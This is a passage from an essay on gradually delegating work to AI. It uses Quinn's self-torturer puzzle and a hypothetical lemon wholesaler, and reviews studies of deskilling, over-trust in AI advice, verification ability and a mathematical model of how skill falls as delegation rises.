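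A chance of 5% or more in five years is alarming if it is accurate. Saeri and colleagues caution that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The threshold for a catastrophe was also fairly low in one respect, since a financial loss of $100 billion, about a thousandth of annual world output, was enough. But experts could have underestimated the chance of loss of agency, because they may find a slow loss of influence harder to picture than a cyberattack on such a scale. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) adds that the 24 probabilities should not be added together, because the categories overlap.

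Experts in the study assessed who would suffer from the risks and who should act, but not whether full delegation is worse than none. For nearly all the risks, they judged AI users and the affected public to be highly or extremely vulnerable. They gave the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and rated the affected public only minimally to moderately responsible. One expert explained that affected people lack both the agency and the leverage to reduce the risk. The wholesaler's former buyers are in that position, since they lose their jobs without a say in any of the hundred handovers.

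## Whether the principal can judge how far things have gone

The self-torturer may end up in agony, but he will know it. Every week he can try any setting and then go back. He wants the same things at 900 as he did at 0, and the current never dulls his capacity to feel pain. Someone who delegates to an AI can't count on any of these conditions.

### What a trial week leaves out

The wholesaler can try full delegation for a week, letting the AI make all 200 decisions while nobody reads any of them, and then go back to p = 0.36. The managers would learn how many hours this saves and whether customers complain, but almost nothing about disasters. At the 1 in 100,000 risk of ruin per decision assumed earlier, there is only about a 0.2% chance that any of the 200 decisions would be ruinous.

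The trial week also can't show the managers what years without practice would do to the buyers, whose skills are still fresh. If 400 crates of lemons arrive on the Wednesday, any buyer will know that something has gone wrong and which customers might take the surplus. After five years at p = 1, perhaps nobody at the firm would. The trial shows only how convenient full delegation is while the firm still has people who can step in when something goes wrong.

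Budolfson has a similar doubt about Quinn's own free trial. Someone who has felt every setting still doesn't know what it is like to live with the pain, or how it compares with a fortune they have never had. But a minute at 800 does at least let them feel the pain at that setting, whereas a week of full delegation doesn't let the principal experience deskilling, because deskilling takes longer than a week.

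The firm would learn more about the later years from testing people who have been away from the work than from a trial week. For example, a buyer who returns from a year's parental leave could work through a batch of test orders on the first morning back. One result proves little, though, and a year at home is different from a year of watching an AI place orders.

### When dependence changes what people want

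In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls preferences adaptive when people stop wanting what they can't have, without choosing to and usually without noticing. He distinguishes this from learning. Someone who prefers town or country depending on where they currently live has only adapted, while someone who has tried both and keeps the same preference wherever they live has probably learned something.

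Suppose the wholesaler's owner says, after three years at p = 0.9, that she never really liked haggling with growers. She may have learned that she prefers free mornings, or she may have come to dislike haggling because she would now be bad at it. To find out which, she could go back to buying until she has regained her skill and then see whether she still wants to stop.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices that people cannot assess beforehand. A transformative experience teaches a person something they could learn only by having it, and changes what they care about. Paul's main real-life example is becoming a parent. In a fanciful example, people can become vampires, and every vampire recommends it, but a human cannot tell whether that is because the life is good or because vampires have different tastes.

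Quinn's condition of stable preferences more or less holds for the shareholders of a wholesaler that lets an AI buy its lemons, because they want profit both before and after. The condition is less likely to hold for a person who lets an AI decide whom to date, what to say to a friend and when to change jobs. That person may come to care less about deciding for themselves, and then be content with an arrangement that would have horrified them at the start.

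In Quinn's case, the man at 0 and the man at 1,000 agree that 0 is better, so we don't have to choose between their judgments. With delegation, the earlier principal doesn't know what life with the AI is like, and the later one may no longer know what life without it is like. Giving the earlier principal a veto seems too strict, since people reasonably stop caring about skills they no longer need, such as long division. But the later principal's contentment is weak evidence that they are better off if they couldn't manage without the AI, and much stronger evidence if they still could but choose not to.

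### Losing the skill that would reveal the loss

Recognising agony takes no training, but a person has to know the price of olive oil to tell that the firm has paid too much for it. Diabetes is a closer comparison to delegation than Quinn's dial, because it can make an injury worse and also remove the warning. It can destroy the feeling in a person's feet, so that they walk for days on a wound that would otherwise have hurt.

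*Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that people who stop doing a task may lose the ability to judge how well someone else does it. A principal could then delegate the task but not accurately assess the outcome. The paper tentatively suggests that delegation systems should sometimes give people work that an AI would do more efficiently, purely to keep them in practice.

The danger is greatest when judging a decision takes the same knowledge as making it. To judge whether 40 crates was the right order for a bank holiday weekend, a buyer needs to know the customers, the growers and the weather, the same things they need to know to place the order. By contrast, a restaurant critic can recognise a bad soup without being able to make a good one, and anyone can see that a lemon is mouldy.

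Wood and Rebera (2026) are more optimistic. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, they argue that people with sound character and judgment can responsibly use systems whose inner workings they can't see, if they have a minimum of knowledge about what the systems do. That may be right about an experienced buyer, but they trace good judgment partly to experience and well-trained intuitions, which a buyer develops by making purchases.

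Some principals never had the skill to judge the AI's work. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives the example of a project manager who leaves technical design to an AI and judges its proposals by budget and timetable, but lacks the engineering background to assess their security. A manager who joins the wholesaler at p = 0.8 and has never ordered lemons is in the same position.

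People who lack the relevant skill tend to judge by signs that are easier to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy. Even experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Such signs are unreliable because an AI can be just as fluent when it is wrong.

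### Six months of confidence ratings

The best evidence would be a study that followed people for years and regularly tested whether they could still spot an AI's mistakes. The study by Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, only partly fits that description. They surveyed students and academic staff at a German technical university three times over about six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52% of participants to 96%.

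| | First wave | Second wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 36 | 23 |
| Believed they could check answers to difficult problems | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| Believed they could check answers to complex problems | 65.0% | 72.7% | 59.1% |
| Test answers that were correct | 75.0% | 76.1% | 72.3% |

The second and third rows measure confidence, not ability. Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested whether anyone could verify an answer, and suggest that later studies plant mistakes in AI solutions and see who finds them. The last row measures performance on four mathematical problems that people could solve with or without ChatGPT, and that performance barely changed.

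The study is also very small. Some people dropped out between waves and others joined, so the three groups differ. The researchers ran no statistical tests, and the fall from 85.7% to 68.1%, or from about 18 of 21 people to 15 of 22, could easily be chance.

The confidence figures are also mixed. On the hardest of the four problems, the share who said they could prove their answer correct rose from 67% to 80%, and the share who believed it was correct rose from 64% to 94%. About half of the answers submitted for that problem were right in every wave. (One table in the paper gives 13% for the last wave, but the paper's count is 11 out of 23.) This gap between belief and performance is more worrying than the falling confidence, because people whose confidence fell along with their ability would at least have a warning.

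### How well people catch a wrong AI

Controlled experiments give clearer results. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot. In the first four conversations, some chatbots always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. The researchers then measured how often the chatbot persuaded people in the fifth.

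When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, chatbots that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and chatbots that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the chatbots that had always been wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for those that had always been right. People without feedback had learned nothing about a chatbot's reliability from four conversations in which it was wrong every time. People's trust started high rather than building up gradually, and it fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

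Jones and colleagues chose questions that people find hard. In a preliminary test, students answered 47% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The participants are therefore like a manager who has never bought lemons. The experiments show how people judge an AI when they lack the relevant knowledge, but not that using AI causes them to lose it.

People also do badly on some easier puzzles. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean accepting an AI's answer in place of one's own reasoning. In their experiment, participants worked on problems from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Some worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give either correct answers or confident wrong ones (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves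 individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that accuracy fell to about 31% when the chatbot was wrong, and that having the chatbot made people more confident even then. People who enjoy thinking hard were better at resisting the wrong answers.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgment followed the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 27% of participants said they had become better at detecting fake content, although their measured performance had got worse. Those participants would have answered wrongly if asked whether they were still good at it.

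Some results are more encouraging. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions the AI had got right, without lowering it on questions the AI had got wrong. Incentives also help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to mostly wrong advice answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right. When they were paid for accuracy, they relied on the AI less and overrode it more often. The wholesaler could pay its buyers a bonus for each mistake they catch.

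### Advancing until one can tell

Budolfson advises the self-torturer to keep advancing one setting at a time until he can tell that he is past the optimum, and then stop. If he planned at setting 0 to stop at, say, 15, he would be guessing, because he learns what the pain and the money are worth to him only by living with them.

He compares this to a game in which someone secretly draws a number between 1 and 1,000. Each day the player may stay in or stop. On day n, staying in pays $10,000 if the secret number is greater than n, and costs $100 otherwise. The player cannot know the best day to stop, but can stay in until the first loss and then leave. This works because the loss is small and immediate.

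The self-torturer gets his warning more slowly, but it becomes clearer as he goes on, because the pain keeps growing. With delegation, the warning can fade while the harm grows. Take the earlier case in which each handover costs the wholesaler $100 a week in missed mistakes and the best stopping point is the 36th. Assume that its staff at first recognise every costly mistake once it has happened, but that each handover lowers this share by one percentage point. After k handovers the mistakes cost 100k dollars a week, of which the firm recognises

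100k × (1 − k/100) = 100k − k² dollars.

| Handovers made | Staff time saved per week | Real cost of mistakes | Cost the firm recognises | Real gain | Gain the firm sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $4,550 | $2,000 | $1,600 | $2,550 | $2,950 |
| 36 | $6,750 | $3,600 | $2,304 | $3,150 | $4,446 |
| 50 | $7,625 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $2,625 | $5,125 |
| 77 | $7,700 | $7,700 | $1,771 | $0 | $5,929 |
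| 100 | $7,700 | $10,000 | $0 | −$2,300 | $7,700 |

After the 50th handover, the cost the firm recognises falls while the real cost rises. Every handover seems to leave the firm better off, and p = 1 looks best. A firm that followed Budolfson's advice exactly would never stop. Its total profit would fall, but the managers could blame the weather or a new competitor.

The advice works fairly well if the ability to recognise mistakes fades slowly. If each handover lowers the share by half a percentage point instead of one, the firm stops at the 44th handover and earns only $180 a week less than it could have.

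Even a reliable warning may not be enough to make someone stop. White imagines a self-torturer who makes no plan and assumes he will stop before the pain gets too bad. He feels the pain clearly but still takes the money every week, and he ends up at the last setting.

A safer rule for delegation is to continue only while one could still tell if one had gone too far. Before the first handover, the wholesaler could set a minimum, such as staff recognising 80% of costly mistakes, and stop handing over work when their recognition rate falls to that level. Unlike a plan to stop at a particular setting, this doesn't require anyone to know beforehand where the optimum is. The firm in the table would stop at the 20th handover, which would leave it $600 a week short of the best it could do but keep it from reaching the bottom row.

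### Letting someone else judge

A principal who can no longer judge the AI's decisions could rely on something or someone else to judge them. For some decisions, the results are enough. If the AI buys lemons that go mouldy in two days, customers will send them back, even if the firm's buyers have forgotten how to judge lemons themselves. Feedback of this kind allowed people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues to tell a good adviser from a bad one. But a bad loan may take a year to go wrong, and customers won't tell the firm that it could have charged them more.

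A second AI could check the first. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that uses an automated checker alongside its own staff and decides how much to spend on keeping those staff in practice. The better the checker, the less a skilled person adds while the checker is working, so the organisation spends less on practice. The table gives the simulated results after a long period without a breakdown.

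| Checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% |

The organisation in this model foresees the loss of skill and bears the whole cost of any errors. Over a long history that includes breakdowns, it misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the worst, so giving up human skill can be the right choice on average. But the organisation then depends on noticing when the checker fails. This is much harder when the checker keeps running after the work has changed in ways it cannot handle than when an outage is announced. Gan and Gan recommend testing the checker regularly on new cases.

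People also need tests to judge how far their skills have declined. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls deskilling the easiest to detect of the harms it discusses, because a learner who used to pass an assessment starts to do worse on it.

The planted-error test described earlier needs one addition, which is a supply of correct orders. A buyer who rejects everything catches every mistake. Gan and Gan therefore use a standard measure of how well someone can tell bad cases from good ones,

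d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct cases rejected),

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Buyers who catch 90% of errors and wrongly reject 5% of good orders score 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9. If they still catch 90% a few years later but now reject 40% of good orders, they score about 1.5. They have lost nearly half of their ability by this measure, although the share of errors they catch has not changed at all.

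Records of how busy the staff are cannot replace such a test. In the interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, no single behaviour reliably marked good or bad oversight, and frequent interaction with the AI did not show that anyone was checking its work. Someone also has to keep measuring. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automation does not maintain manual skills. Gan and Gan report that three years later, government auditors found that the regulator was not in a good position to determine how often pilots did so. The rules are stricter in nuclear power, where every licensed reactor operator in the United States must pass an operating test each year.

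Planted errors measure only how well people catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, and the failures that matter most may be unfamiliar. Whoever writes the test also has to know which orders are wrong. The wholesaler could hire a retired buyer to write it, or exchange tests with a firm in another city. That works as long as some people outside the firm still buy lemons for a living. If every wholesaler delegates at about the same time, the outside experts will get out of practice along with the buyers they are supposed to test.

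## How skill goes on changing after a handover

Unlike a setting on the dial, a level of delegation can get worse while the wholesaler stays at it, because its buyers' skill depends on how much buying they do. Their skill changes slowly, so a handover can keep doing damage for years after the wholesaler has stopped handing over more work.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model this process mathematically.

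### Two equations

The model tracks the delegation level p and a person's skill θ (theta) over time. Skill measures how well the person does the work without AI, on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI's skill, written a, is measured on the same scale. Someone with skill θ has an average performance loss of (1 − θ)², which is 0 for perfect skill and 0.25 for a skill of 0.5.

Practice raises skill, and does so faster when people do more of the work themselves (1 − p) and have more left to learn (1 − θ). Delegation lowers it, and does so faster when the AI does more of the work (p) and people have more skill to lose (θ). In symbols,

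rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ].

The decay rate Δ (delta) sets how strongly disuse counts against practice. The factor θ(1 − θ) keeps skill between 0 and 1.

The second equation describes how delegation responds to results. The principal compares the loss from its own people's work with the loss from the AI's, and moves towards whichever is smaller:

rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²].

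When the AI is more skilled than the people, the bracket is positive and p rises, and when the people are more skilled, p falls. The constant κ (kappa) sets how quickly the principal reacts.

### Stopping at a fixed level

Suppose first that the wholesaler ignores results and keeps p where it is. Skill stops changing once practice balances disuse, which happens at

θ = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp).

| Delegation level | Skill settles at (Δ = 2) | Skill settles at (Δ = 0.5) |
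|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| p = 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| p = 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| p = 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| p = 1 | 0 | 0 |

At Δ = 2, which Huang and Vishnoi use in their illustrations, early handovers reduce long-run skill the most. The wholesaler's first handover lowers the final figure by about 0.02, and its hundredth lowers it by about 0.005. If the first handovers also save the most staff time, as in the earlier example, they are both the most profitable and the most damaging. But early handovers do more damage than later ones only when Δ is greater than 1. At Δ = 0.5, the hundredth handover lowers the final figure four times as much as the first.

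Skill takes time to reach these values. The model doesn't specify its unit of time, so suppose it is three months. If the wholesaler makes no more handovers after its 20th, with its buyers' skill at 0.9, their skill still falls to 0.8 in about eleven months and to 0.7 after another year and a half.

This limits what a test with planted errors can show. In the week after the 20th handover, the buyers would do almost as well as before, and the managers might conclude that p = 0.2 was safe. To measure a level's full effect on the buyers' skill, the firm has to stay at that level and test again a year or two later. A firm that makes a handover every week never does this, so its test results make each level look safer than it is.

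If the level of delegation stays fixed, the loss of skill eventually levels off. In the example, the buyers' skill never falls below 0.67, and a new buyer who starts at 0.4 improves towards the same figure. A firm that finds 0.67 acceptable can stop at that level of delegation, as the self-torturer can stop at a tolerable setting, but it has to judge the level by where skill will settle rather than by where skill is now.

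### When delegation follows results

Few firms would keep delegation fixed regardless of results. If the AI's orders turn out better than the buyers', the firm lets the AI place more orders, which leaves the buyers less practice and makes them worse. If the buyers do better, the firm gives them more work and they improve. Both processes reinforce themselves, so the model with both equations has two stable outcomes. Either people reach perfect skill and delegate nothing (θ = 1, p = 0), or the AI does everything and people's skill falls to zero (θ = 0, p = 1).

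A balance point lies between the two. With an AI skill of 0.5 and Δ = 2, it is at θ = 0.5 and p = 1/3. There the buyers are exactly as good as the AI, so the firm has no reason to change p, and practice exactly offsets disuse. This is called a saddle point, and it works like the top of a mountain pass, where a ball can rest but almost any push sends it down into one valley or the other.

The ridge between the valleys corresponds to a boundary through the saddle point. Huang and Vishnoi prove that this boundary is a single rising curve. A firm that delegates more than the boundary allows for its level of skill ends up with no skill, and one that delegates less ends up with perfect skill. Their proof compares two firms and shows that the one that starts with less skill or more delegation never gets ahead of the other.

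With the default settings (κ = 3), the boundary is at about p = 0.24 for a skill of 0.4, 0.33 for a skill of 0.5 and 0.73 for a skill of 0.9. Skilled people can therefore delegate a lot and still recover, while beginners can delegate only a little. A firm that trains its buyers before delegating can end up with very different skill levels from one that delegates first and trains them afterwards.

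If two wholesalers both have buyers with a skill of 0.5, a single handover can decide what becomes of them. Say one delegates at p = 0.33 and the other at p = 0.34, which is one handover more or less. The first ends up with expert buyers and no AI, and the second with an AI and nobody who can buy. The firms look alike for a long time, however. If the unit of time is again three months, skill at either firm takes roughly two years or more to move by even 0.05.

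A firm can also cross the boundary without making a handover. Suppose a wholesaler is at p = 0.3 with a skill of 0.5, which is just on the safe side. Its best buyer retires and average skill drops to 0.4. The boundary for that skill is at p = 0.24, so the firm, still at p = 0.3, is now on course for the low-skill outcome.

On Quinn's dial, each increment of current does about as much harm as the one before, and the self-torturer stays at whatever setting he stops at. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, however, one unnoticed step can matter far more than the steps before and after it, because it changes where the firm is heading.

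Real firms wouldn't face such a sharp line. Holidays, illness and luck would push firms near the boundary across it in both directions, so a range of delegation levels could lead to either outcome.

### What the model takes for granted

The contrast between perfect skill and none comes partly from the model's simplifications. Huang and Vishnoi use the model to study the general shape of the process and have not fitted it to real people. They explain how to estimate its parameters by regularly testing people without AI on randomly chosen tasks. But they illustrate the method only with synthetic data, so nobody knows whether Δ is 2 or 0.2 for lemon buyers.

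They also assume that people who never practise fall to zero. Someone who bought lemons for twenty years presumably remembers something, and may learn from watching the AI. In a variant of the model with such learning, skill at full delegation settles at

θ = βa / (β + Δ),

where β is the strength of the learning. With β = 1, Δ = 2 and an AI skill of 0.9, that gives 0.3. The same learning pulls down anyone who is better than the AI, since they too drift towards its level.

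A more serious assumption is that people who practise enough always reach perfect skill, while the AI stays below it. This guarantees that someone working alone eventually overtakes the AI. It also lets Huang and Vishnoi prove that a person who starts out worse than the AI gains from it for a while but would have done better in the end without it. The assumption fails in chess, where no amount of practice lets a player catch up with a chess program. If a buyer's skill can never exceed 0.8 and the AI's is 0.9, the AI's results are always better and p never falls. The high-skill outcome then disappears, and so does the long-run loss of output.

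The table shows what happens in the model as the AI gets better. The last column assumes that a beginner has a skill of 0.4 and no AI, and that one unit of time is three months.

| AI skill | Delegation level at the saddle point | Performance loss in the low-skill outcome | Time for an unaided beginner to match the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 2 months |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 15 months |
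| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.01 | under 3 years |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 26 years |

As AI skill (a) approaches 1, almost any amount of delegation leads to the low-skill outcome, but the performance loss in that outcome, (1 − a)², approaches zero. At a = 0.99, a firm that refused the AI to protect its buyers' skill would take 26 years to do as well as one that used it, and would then gain almost nothing.

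At that point the firm gets excellent orders, but its control is still at stake. It can't trade for a week without the AI, and it has little bargaining power when the supplier raises the price. Its output also depends on the AI's reliability. With a skill of zero, the buyers' own performance loss is 1, the worst possible, and the firm would suffer it on any day the AI was unavailable.

AI skill also changes while a firm's own skill and p stay the same. A wholesaler with a skill of 0.6 and p = 0.3 is safe when the AI's skill is 0.5, because p is below the boundary of about 0.43. Once the AI reaches 0.8, the boundary falls below 0.11 and the same firm is no longer safe. Huang and Vishnoi also find that people who would have kept their skill alongside a weaker AI can lose it as the AI improves.

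A firm that wrongly believes the AI is at 0.8 behaves the same way, but it gets the output of an AI at 0.5, so its performance loss is 0.25 instead of 0.04.

One remedy in the paper is to add a fixed penalty to the AI's loss whenever the principal compares it with a person's. For an AI at 0.8, a penalty of 0.21 raises the apparent loss from 0.04 to 0.25 and moves the saddle point back to p = 1/3. The wholesaler could apply this by leaving an order with a buyer unless the AI is clearly better at it.

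### Skill that experienced people lose

To find out whether real people lose skill this way, researchers have to test them without the AI. *AI as Teammate*, the paper on medical training, distinguishes deskilling, in which people lose an ability through disuse, from never-skilling, in which they fail to acquire it, and mis-skilling, in which they learn something faulty that passes for competence. The wholesaler's experienced buyers risk deskilling, while its trainees risk never-skilling and mis-skilling.

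The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021. The AI was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

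Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and in 22.4% of 648 examinations after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average. AI assisted with about half of the examinations in the second period, so the doctors still had plenty of practice without it.

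A drop of that size within a few months is surprising, and the study can't establish that AI caused it. Poland suspended its screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and may have been seeing different patients. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come. Detection rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they had started highest, as would happen if those early rates had been partly luck.

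In the second period, doctors who had the AI switched on found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the AI may look useful in trials partly because it has weakened the doctors' unaided work. But the rate would also have fallen if the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

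| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The differences between the first and last phases could all be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to provide some evidence about bigger losses. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by an estimated 31% after adjustment, whereas the Norwegian confidence intervals include a fall of at most about 24% for either group.

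The two results may still be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian measure also excludes the smallest polyps. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, so any real loss may have been in small growths that the Norwegian trial didn't count. Some of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and by then they had had about another year to learn.

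Other colonoscopy studies are more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI held steady, though ordinary learning over three years could have hidden a loss. A commentary on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it "a reassuring signal". *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better on their own, but the study had only six participants. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

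None of this tests the claim that skill goes on falling at a fixed delegation level. Testing it would require at least three unaided tests of the same people, months apart, while their use of AI stayed the same. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes the closest study, in which people used AI to judge claims over several weeks. Their accuracy on new claims, measured immediately after they used AI, declined from week to week.

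### A drop within fifteen minutes

Unaided performance can also fall too quickly for forgetting to be the cause. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people in all. In the first, some participants could use a chatbot for twelve fraction problems and then lost it without warning for the last three. They solved 57% of those three and skipped 20%, while people who had never had the chatbot solved 74% and skipped 11%.

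That comparison was unfair to the chatbot group. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and the chatbot could help weak participants reach three. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a test taken before anyone had help. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% against 89%.

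How people had used the chatbot seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without a chatbot. The groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, but people chose how to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The participants seem more likely to have lost willingness than ability, since people don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes and their pay did not depend on their answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder than before. Each use of AI would then make the next one more tempting, much like the loop in Huang and Vishnoi's model, except that effort would drive it instead of results. The researchers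 tested people straight away, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day.

A buyer who misses planted errors in the wholesaler's tests after a year of approving the AI's orders may have lost the skill or may just have stopped trying. Paying buyers for each error they find would help tell the two apart.

### Skill that people never acquire

The experimental evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with AI and some without. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of competitive programmers, reports that the trial had 52 developers and assigned them to the two groups at random.

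Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need to supervise an AI that writes it. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who had handed the work over to the AI completely learned least. These developers missed a chance to learn but didn't lose any skill they had before the experiment.

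*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) brings together several trials with learners, including those by Bastani and colleagues, Barcaui, and Contractor and Reyes. The trials' results differ a good deal.

| Trial | Participants | Help they received | Unaided result, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 school students learning mathematics, across all groups | Ordinary chatbot | 17% lower |
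| Bastani and colleagues | The same trial | Chatbot that gave hints instead of solutions | No detectable difference |
| Barcaui | 120 students | Unrestricted chatbot | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 people | AI assistant | 0.27 standard deviations higher |

In the first trial, the ordinary chatbot raised students' scores on practice problems by 48%, so a teacher who saw only those scores would have thought they were learning faster. The gap in Barcaui's study was still there after 45 days, so it can't be a passing reluctance to make an effort.

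Contractor and Reyes found the opposite, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain things, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it. Fan reads the trials as showing that the outcome depends on who does the thinking, but notes that no trial has assigned this at random. Researchers can give people a chatbot that offers only hints, but they can't make people think about the hints.

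Newer experiments mostly fit that pattern. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), game players with AI help finished with an average of 27.3 of 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for players without it. In later rounds without AI, the players who had received help had no reliable advantage. Among them, those who did better with AI tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31). In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback intended to make people think about how they were using AI protected their learning. They did about as well on an unaided test as people who had never had AI.

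In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help in the middle phase of a logic-puzzle study later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may simply have asked more often. Middle-phase results overstated how well those who asked would later do alone, and slightly understated it for the others because they were still improving.

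Studies outside the laboratory are larger but harder to interpret. Fan cites a study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their results fell on supervised tests of what they remembered but rose on unsupervised ones. *When the Scaffold Stays On* found a change in how competitive programmers practise that is consistent with the use of AI, but does not claim that AI caused it. The change came from newcomers rather than from established programmers who had taken up AI. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is reducing skill across the population, because the large datasets rarely include tests without AI and the experiments that do are small.

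A firm can be harmed as much by skill that newcomers never acquire as by skill that veterans lose. Suppose the wholesaler's five buyers all have a skill of 0.9 and lose none of it, however much the AI does. One retires every two years, and each replacement learns the job beside the AI and reaches only 0.5. After ten years the average has fallen from 0.9 to 0.5, although no individual has become worse. If the firm compared each buyer's test results with their own earlier ones, it would find no decline. To see the loss, it would have to compare the newcomers with what their predecessors could do at the same stage.

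## Whether decisions can be taken back

The self-torturer cannot turn Quinn's dial back. At setting 700 he may wish he had stopped at 200, but he can only stay where he is or go on. A principal that hands decisions to an AI can usually take them back, at least at first. Deskilling makes delegation more like Quinn's case, because a firm whose buyers have forgotten how to buy will find it harder to take purchasing decisions back from the AI.

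The self-torturer can't turn the dial back because he agreed not to when he took the deal, and that ban is as strict at setting 1 as at setting 900. The wholesaler made no such agreement, and the day after its first handover a buyer can take back the lemon order with one phone call. If nobody at the firm can do so ten years later, it will be because of the firm's own handovers.

Two handovers that save the same number of hours can therefore differ in how much harder they make it to undo them and the handovers before them. In the earlier example, the wholesaler's best stopping point was the 36th handover, which saves $100 a week and costs $100 a week in missed mistakes. If each handover also makes it harder to go back, and the firm would pay $20 a week to avoid that, it should stop at the 32nd. But a firm that can still go back also has more reason to start. The self-torturer has to live with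 a mistaken step for the rest of his life, while a wholesaler that dislikes its first month of AI lemon orders can return to its old method, having lost a few hundred dollars at most.

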